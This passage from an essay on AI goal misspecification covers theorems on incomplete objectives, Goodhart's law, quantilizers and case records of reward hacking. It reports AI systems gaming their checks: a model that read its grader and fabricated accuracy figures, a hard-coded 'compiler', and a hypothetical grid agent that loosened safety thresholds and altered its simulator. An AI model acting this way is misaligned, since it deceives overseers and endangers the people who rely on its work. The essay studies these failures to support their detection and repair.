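In the table, y cannot fall below zero, which caps the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which an incomplete goal eventually makes people worse off than any level they care to name. One condition is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The other is that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set.)

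If people value x + y, the second condition fails. The state (1,000, −990) stays within the budget and is exactly as good as (5, 5), so the robot can go on trading y for x forever at no cost to anyone. Now suppose the harm doubles with every unit of y that people lose:

U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

This is about −0.06 at (5, 5), about −1 at (10, 0), −32 at (15, −5) and −1,024 at (20, −10), so a lower floor leads to a worse final outcome.

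Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the theorem's second condition. It holds if the benefit of a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as people get more of it. This assumes that benefits and resource use add up across attributes, and that the resources needed for a little more of any attribute never shrink to almost nothing. Economists think that returns diminish for most goods. It is harder to judge whether losses have a floor. Many do in reality, but the floor may be as bad as death.

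The model's least realistic assumption is probably that everything people value competes for the same resources. Russell's more cautious claim, that optimisation will often push omitted variables to extremes, doesn't depend on this assumption.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes would help. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so it can only do good, but someone would have to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and partly unknown set of things. In the second, the person keeps changing the goal so that it always mentions whatever they currently care about most. Suppose people value √x + √y and the world starts at (9, 1), where the value is 4. Pursuing a goal that mentions only y raises the value to 4.47 at (5, 5), then lowers it to 4 at (1, 9) and 3.16 at (0, 10). The person has to change the goal before it starts to do harm, so the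 guarantee requires a robot that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions, and doesn't interfere when someone edits its goal.

### How much a safe goal has to contain

A designer who can't rely on changing the goal later has to put enough into it at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much is enough in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome regardless of how the agent brought it about. A utility function over outcomes is one example.

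Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best result an agent can expect if it has no information about the world or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot that moved its joints at random would fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. The "primordial value" is the expected result when a highly capable agent knows the world well and maximises a goal unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call an expected result below it catastrophic. If the threshold is close to the contemporary value, a result only slightly worse than the fallen robot's may count as a catastrophe.

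Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's wishes that a goal must carry if a maximiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D

D = t × log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))

Here t is the threshold and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over all the worlds it might find itself in. (If outcomes differ in this, a is the highest chance for any of them.)

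With invented values of t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a = one in a million, D is about 4.48 − 0.50, or 4 bits. The goal must therefore contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

A simplified case shows where the million comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible, and the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 1,000 is good. The maximiser will bring about the outcome the goal ranks highest in the possible group, so the designer has to provide for all million groups. Singling out a good outcome in a group takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A threshold of 0.5 requires the designer to succeed in only half the groups, which reduces the average to about 4 bits per group.

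Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the whole future stream of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to provide for millions or billions of them. A million outcomes at one terabyte each would take 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, two trillion times the figure above.

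Replacing the 4 bits with terabytes is questionable. Describing an outcome in full may well take a terabyte, but the theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, 10 bits are enough, however long the full description is. Safe futures may really be astronomically rare, since almost every possible stream of data is meaningless noise, but a short rule could still separate ordinary futures from noise. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent.

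### Do outcomes resemble each other?

Independence here means that learning how good one outcome is gives no clue about any other. Human values aren't independent in this sense, since anyone who learns that the hospital's managers object to turning away sixty patients can guess that they would object to turning away fifty-nine. Formulas depend on such similarities, because a single term for patients treated covers an unlimited number of possible days.

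Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some resemblance between outcomes. It groups outcomes into independent cells, and all outcomes within a cell are equally good. The formula is the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that this chance may be just as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same worlds.

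The minimum number of bits the goal needs depends heavily on that argument. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If they are all possible in exactly the same worlds, the cell's attainability is also one in a million, and the goal still needs 4 million bits. If each is possible independently of the others, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, and the minimum drops to about 6 bits.

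Neither extreme is believable, as 6 bits is barely a word. But the truth is probably far below the paper's figures. Far more possible worlds would allow some day on which everybody at the hospital gets treated than would allow one exact sequence of events there. Designers may also know a lot about where the machine will work, so they have fewer possibilities to provide for.

A goal short enough to read may carry too little information to be safe. This is an inference from Marklund and colleagues' theorem, as they don't discuss whether people can read a goal. The hospital's first formula has fewer than 100 characters, so it can't hold more than about 800 bits. By a common estimate, English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so 4 million bits would make a book longer than *War and Peace*, which a team of inspectors could read. A terabyte would take one person about ten thousand years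 to read without a break. Whether a safe goal can be readable depends on which figure is closer to the amount of information it needs, and nobody has measured attainability for a real machine.

The theorem also covers goals learned from data, where the bits have to come from the examples. A formula that refers to a trained model can therefore use far more information than people can read in the formula itself.

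### Goodhart's law among the highest scores

Even a goal that is nearly right on average may be a poor guide to the few options a maximiser would choose. This is a case of Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error, and ask how closely M and G are related among the options with the highest M.

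The loss depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a very high score still usually means a good option. By the paper's rule of thumb, a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal stays useful until someone selects roughly the top one in 50 billion options. If errors follow a power law, as city sizes do, huge ones are much more common, and the same measure stays useful only until someone selects about the top 14%. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

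El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising past the limit is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The harm may be mild. If the errors are unrelated to the goal, choosing the highest scores eventually amounts to choosing the largest errors, and the true value falls back to that of an option picked at random. A hospital choosing among ordinary schedules would only have wasted its money on the program, but the result would be much worse if the options included every way of rearranging the world.

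Errors can also be larger where the true value is lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected value can then fall without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption of independence, gives an example where maximising the measure reduces the goal to zero, its minimum. Omissions seem likely to produce this kind of error. When x and y share a budget and the written goal mentions only x, the highest-scoring state has the whole budget going to x and none to y.

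Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are right that the point is hard to find, since it depends on rare errors that designers have seldom seen, but this also makes it hard to know where to put the limit.

### Less than the maximum

Soft optimisation means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited force. One way to do it is to start with the probabilities of ordinary behaviour and shift them towards higher scores:

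new probability ∝ ordinary probability × exp(λ × score)

With λ = 0 the agent ignores the goal, and as λ grows it becomes a maximiser. Marklund and colleagues use this rule to prove "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits a goal may carry, some goal of that size, used with some λ above zero, gives a better expected result than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed ways of behaving sometimes differ in how well they turn out. So a short, readable goal can be useful even if maximising it would be a disaster. The law guarantees only that a suitable λ exists, and doesn't provide a way to find it or show how large the gain would be.

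*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a system has five possible outputs.

| Output | Ordinary probability | True value | Written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for a, b and c, which make up 96% of ordinary behaviour, and badly wrong for the two rare outputs. Without any optimisation, the average true value is 0.31. It rises to about 0.67 when λ is around 6, falls to 0.40 at λ = 20, and approaches 0.10 as e displaces the other outputs. The written score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

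### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a soft optimiser called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top slice of a distribution, such as the top 10% of actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them.

Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it ordinarily is. The expected loss is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, whatever the goal leaves out. For the top 1%, it is at most a hundred times. Suppose human schedulers would propose refusing difficult cases once in 10,000 plans. A program that picks from the top tenth of their plans would choose refusal at most once in 1,000 times, even if its formula ranks refusal first, whereas a maximiser with the same formula would choose it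 every time.

The size of the slice matters for the five outputs. Picking from the top 20% gives an average true value of 0.79, higher than any value of λ gives, and picking from the top 10% gives 0.69. But the top 1% contains only d and e, and its average of 0.25 is worse than not optimising.

MIRI doesn't present quantilizers as a complete solution. They depend heavily on the choice of ordinary distribution, and they do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low utility. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. For example, a one-in-1,000 risk of refusal each day becomes a 63% chance of at least one refusal over 1,000 days. In a reply to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, an author who likes the idea says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

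The bound also limits performance, because it applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. A plan that people would think of once in a million tries comes up at most once in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model imitating ordinary people is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the method to lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. That forecast is reasonable for companies that want machines to make discoveries, but a hospital that wants a decent schedule for tomorrow would lose much less.

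### The Outcome Pump with gentler settings

The pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is also a soft optimiser if its user sets it gently. Each future is weighted by its original probability times the chance that the pump does *not* reset time. In Yudkowsky's example of a coin toss, a 99% chance of a reset for heads and a 1% chance for tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The same rule shows when the pump would blow up the building. Suppose that without the pump, your mother has a 90% chance of being stuck inside and a 10% chance that a firefighter carries her out, while the chance of an explosion that throws her clear is one in a million. (These figures and the settings in the table are invented.)

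| Future | Original chance | Mild reset | Result | Extreme reset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck inside | 90% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 99.9999999999% | almost 0 |
| Firefighter | 10% | 50% | 98.2% | 99.9999999% | 0.01% |
| Explosion | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.002% | 0% | 99.99% |

Both settings rank the three futures the same way by distance, so they express the same wish. But a firefighter almost certainly rescues her under the mild setting, while the building almost certainly explodes under the extreme one. Rescue starts out 100,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the explosion becomes likelier only if the pump raises its odds relative to rescue by a factor of more than 100,000. The mild setting raises them by a factor of two, and the extreme setting by a factor of a billion.

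Yudkowsky's example of a graded wish is fairly mild by this standard. He suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% if a machine produces $10 and 99.99999% if it produces $100, so the pump favours the larger sum only ten times as much. If the pump treated distance the same way, and the explosion threw your mother ten times as far as a firefighter would carry her, rescue would still be 10,000 times as likely as the explosion.

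He also stipulates that the pump breaks down before it produces anything too improbable. If its chance of breaking down were one in 1,000 and you chose the extreme setting, a breakdown would be about a thousand times as likely as the explosion, so your mother would probably still be inside.

So his conclusion that no wish short of an entire human morality is safe is too strong for a pump on a mild setting. A crude wish about distance can be fairly safe when an outcome people would welcome is already reasonably likely. But this depends on the actual probabilities when the user presses Enter, not on the user's guesses. If every fire engine is an hour away and the gas main is already leaking, even the mild setting may produce the explosion.

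## Are mistakes in coded goals found and repaired in time?

An omission that would be disastrous under strong optimisation does little harm if people notice it early and add the missing term. Programmers have written reward functions and watched agents exploit them for decades, so there is a record of how often people find and fix these mistakes in time. The clearest cases are those where people wrote the objective in code and knew what it rewarded, because a goal hidden inside a network can't explain the failure.

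### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a video game in which most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to knock them over just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

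The problem was obvious to anyone who watched the boat, but someone who saw only the score would have thought the agent raced better than people. The researchers knew that points came from targets, but to predict the result they also had to know that targets reappear and that three of them are placed where a boat can circle. *AI Finds A Way* concludes from this case that designers can't analyse a reward function without considering the environment it will be used in.

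OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people judge its runs, but did not report trying any of them on the boat. Counting each target only once would have been an easy fix.

### Flowers, shields, mould and magnets

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. One of the easiest repairs involved an agent playing Pokémon Red. Peter Whidden wanted the agent to explore, so the code rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. After Whidden looked at the screen there and raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

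In the combat game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies. The researchers patched this. In experiments without that kind of reward, scores rose and training seemed to be going well until the researchers looked at the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they were in control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The researchers closed this loophole by changing how the boundary worked. Fixing the damage reward could not have prevented this, because the fault was in the software around the game.

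A fault can also go unnoticed until a better agent exploits it. One standard task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The code checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent. Earlier methods often failed this check, but one new agent passed it 40% of the time. Researchers examined its runs and found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like a different one at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the check. The agent also got a bonus from a learned model of progress, which nobody could read in the same way, but the faulty check was ordinary code. The researchers suspect that the bonus made the agent explore more thoroughly than its predecessors, which had never found the trick.

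The riskiest of these cases involved a real tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were afraid that something would break and asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it. Every engineer there already knew what the objective had left out, so the repair was quick, but it came only after the controller had strained the real machine.

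*AI Finds A Way* concludes that new objectives need rigorous testing and "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". The NetHack case supports this well, since many agents had in effect tested the check without exposing the fault. The paper also expresses doubt that retraining after each newly discovered exploit can reliably prevent the next one.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because its authors were looking for surprising ones. It also can't show what share of mistakes people find, because nobody can report a mistake they haven't noticed. The published record would look just as reassuring if researchers had found only half of the faults and repaired all of those.

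### Nine wrong goals on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by planting the mistakes themselves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each setting and one or more faulty versions of it, with nine faulty versions in all. They then trained agents of different sizes on the faulty versions and measured how well the agents did on the true one.

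| Type of fault | Example from traffic | Faulty goals tested | True performance fell as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of travel time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage. This may be chance, since there are so few cases, but it fits the earlier point that adjusting weights cannot add a missing term.

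The average-speed example shows how a sensible measure can reward a bad outcome. Cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten cars. If the tenth merges, everyone slows down a little and the average is 20 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine can drive at 25, which raises the average over all ten to 22.5. But the tenth car never arrives, so travel time is much worse. In the experiment, small models let the car merge and larger ones stopped it. The hospital's scheduling program similarly improved its average by refusing difficult patients.

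In four of the five cases where true performance fell, it fell suddenly at a certain model size. A designer who had tested progressively larger models and seen steady results would have had little warning of the drop. In most cases the faulty goals were also positively correlated with the true ones, even in the agents that exploited them, so they were not obviously bad.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software detectors could give the warning by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. For every task, at least one of the three detectors scored above 70%. But each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer would have to know in advance which one to trust.

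Greater capability did not always make things worse. In Riverraid, one faulty goal rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger models also got better at the real game. Whether a result counts as a fall also depends on which goal the researchers chose as the true one. For the diabetes patient, larger models reduced the medical risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true goal was to minimise the patient's costs. Many patients would disagree with that judgement, though the traffic cases are harder to dispute.

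These agents were small networks in simulations, but poor training can't explain the result, because their scores on the written goal generally held steady or rose while their true performance fell.

### Do stronger models exploit less?

Newer experiments mostly use language models that write and run programs. The models' written goal is often a set of automated tests, which is code anyone can read. These experiments are less clear evidence about readable goals, because nobody knows exactly what a language model is pursuing when it tries to pass a test.

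*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a full description and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the description required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

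Nearly every model passed nearly all of the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Giving the models more attempts did not reliably close the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

That is the opposite of the trend in the traffic simulations. I would not conclude much from it, because the gap also measures ordinary incompetence.

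A weak programmer who honestly tries to build a database may get each feature working but fail to connect them. Other cases are clearly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had the test inputs hard-coded.

*EvilGenie* (2025), another set of programming tests, also found that more capable models generally exploited the tests less, with some exceptions. It could not rule out that these models still exploit tests, but on harder tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found some evidence for this, as models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

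A drawback of readable goals is that the machine, like the designers, may be able to inspect the code for loopholes. In one of Thaman's examples, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the script that would check its work and noticed that the script never opened the classifier. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

Longer tests are also more likely to catch an exploit. In the games used by *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several times before they first found an exploit, and then almost always used it again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding the exploit in each game. A test of five games will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while a test of 50 games will miss it 0.5% of the time. If the model first finds the exploit after the test is over, the repetition makes it easy to spot for people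 who are still watching.

### The record of repairs

The optimists have a good case for mistakes that people have found. Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic about powerful agents, but they grant that most recorded examples of reward hacking were benign and that designers can typically patch the objective once someone finds a failure.

Repairs can also work for many tasks at once. Thaman made cheating harder in simple ways. For instance, one model had found the answers in a folder, and after the folder was removed, it solved its task without cheating. Exploits fell from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks.

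Thaman's repair removed an option and left the goal unchanged, as the tokamak team did with the coils. This is often easier than finding the right penalty, because nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for straining a magnet. But it works only while designers can control what the machine is able to do.

### Designing the goal in three steps

Designers could also try to make fewer mistakes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure meant to let people without expertise write a reward function. Knox also led the audit of self-driving cars' reward functions.

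To elicit outcomes, people list everything they want from the task and ask why each item matters until they reach objectives they want for their own sake. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks may really want a short trip. They then choose a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds. If the hospital managers had asked why short waits matter, they would probably have identified the patients' treatment as the objective, even if nobody had thought of refusals. They still might not have realized that they should count the wait from the ambulance's arrival.

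**Selecting terms.** The list of outcomes will usually be too long, and some will be expensive to measure, so people draw a diagram of which outcomes cause which. An outcome is covered if it is in the formula or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking and bumps are the only direct causes of passengers' discomfort, and measuring them costs $2 and $3, while surveying passengers costs $10. The formula can then use braking and bumps instead of discomfort, for a total of $5. Shi and Knox prove that a standard algorithm finds the cheapest selection quickly, even in a large diagram.

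The proof assumes that the diagram is correct. If passengers also dislike driving very close to lorries and the diagram has no arrow for this, the procedure will still count discomfort as covered, and the car will lose no points for driving that close.

The formula is a weighted sum of the chosen terms, and people set the weights by comparing imaginary trips. For example, they might choose between a 20-minute trip with three hard brakings and a 25-minute trip with none. Someone who prefers the longer trip considers three hard brakings worse than five extra minutes, so the formula must penalize each hard braking more than 1 minute 40 seconds of travel time. The software discards all weights inconsistent with this answer and chooses the next question to roughly halve the remaining possibilities. With two terms, ten such questions narrow the range about a thousandfold. The number of questions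 needed grows only a little faster than the number of terms.

This guarantee assumes that the answers are right. If someone misjudges a comparison, the software may discard the correct weights, and later questions cannot bring them back. A weighted sum also cannot express that one good is worthless without another, unless designers build that into one of the terms.

Shi and Knox did not train agents or test the procedure on users, so its benefits in practice are unknown. The closest evidence comes from a similar method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which did at least as well as methods that collect real runs from the environment. But language models chose its terms, and it is not yet known whether hospital managers could choose them well.

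### When the first failure is expensive

In most of these cases, researchers could watch a failure, change a few lines and start again the same day. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case without these advantages. An electricity company has an AI agent run its grid software and rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Every number the company tracks looks good until a catastrophic blackout.

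The company could prevent this by denying the agent access to the thresholds and the simulator, and a competent engineer might well insist on it. People who run dangerous equipment are generally more careful than people who train agents on video games. The tokamak physicists, for example, recognised the strain as soon as they saw which coils the controller was using. So the record from games may underestimate how well designers find and repair mistakes when more is at stake.

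Even careful testing has limits. Suppose the hospital simulates 1,000 days without a serious failure. By the usual statistical rule, the managers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% a day. At that rate, there would still be about 11 failures in ten years of use. That is acceptable if a failure means an annoying schedule, but not if it means a blackout. The calculation also assumes that the real days resemble the simulated ones and that the program stays the same. If the hospital buys a better program, as it did before, the 1,000 days provide little evidence about the new one.

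I think the existing record supports confidence about cheap failures and leaves the expensive ones open.

Researchers could help settle the matter by giving each new generation of agents old objectives that passed their tests, including patched ones. If agents kept finding new exploits like the one in NetHack at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against relying on early tests. If new exploits became rare after a few rounds, that would support the optimists' view that patching comes to an end.

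Researchers could also register coded objectives before anyone uses them and track them all, including the uneventful ones. This would show what share of serious mistakes people catch during testing, which anecdotes cannot. For sudden shifts like those in the traffic simulations, the important evidence would be a detector that gives warning on tasks its designers had never seen.

The most relevant evidence would come from near misses on real equipment. Power companies, hospitals and laboratories could record each time a machine proposed or took an action that scored well but that experts rejected. If reviewers usually stopped such actions before the machine carried them out, mistakes would be getting found and repaired in time even where failures are expensive. Safety would depend on how much strain the equipment could take if reviewers usually found out afterwards, as at the tokamak.
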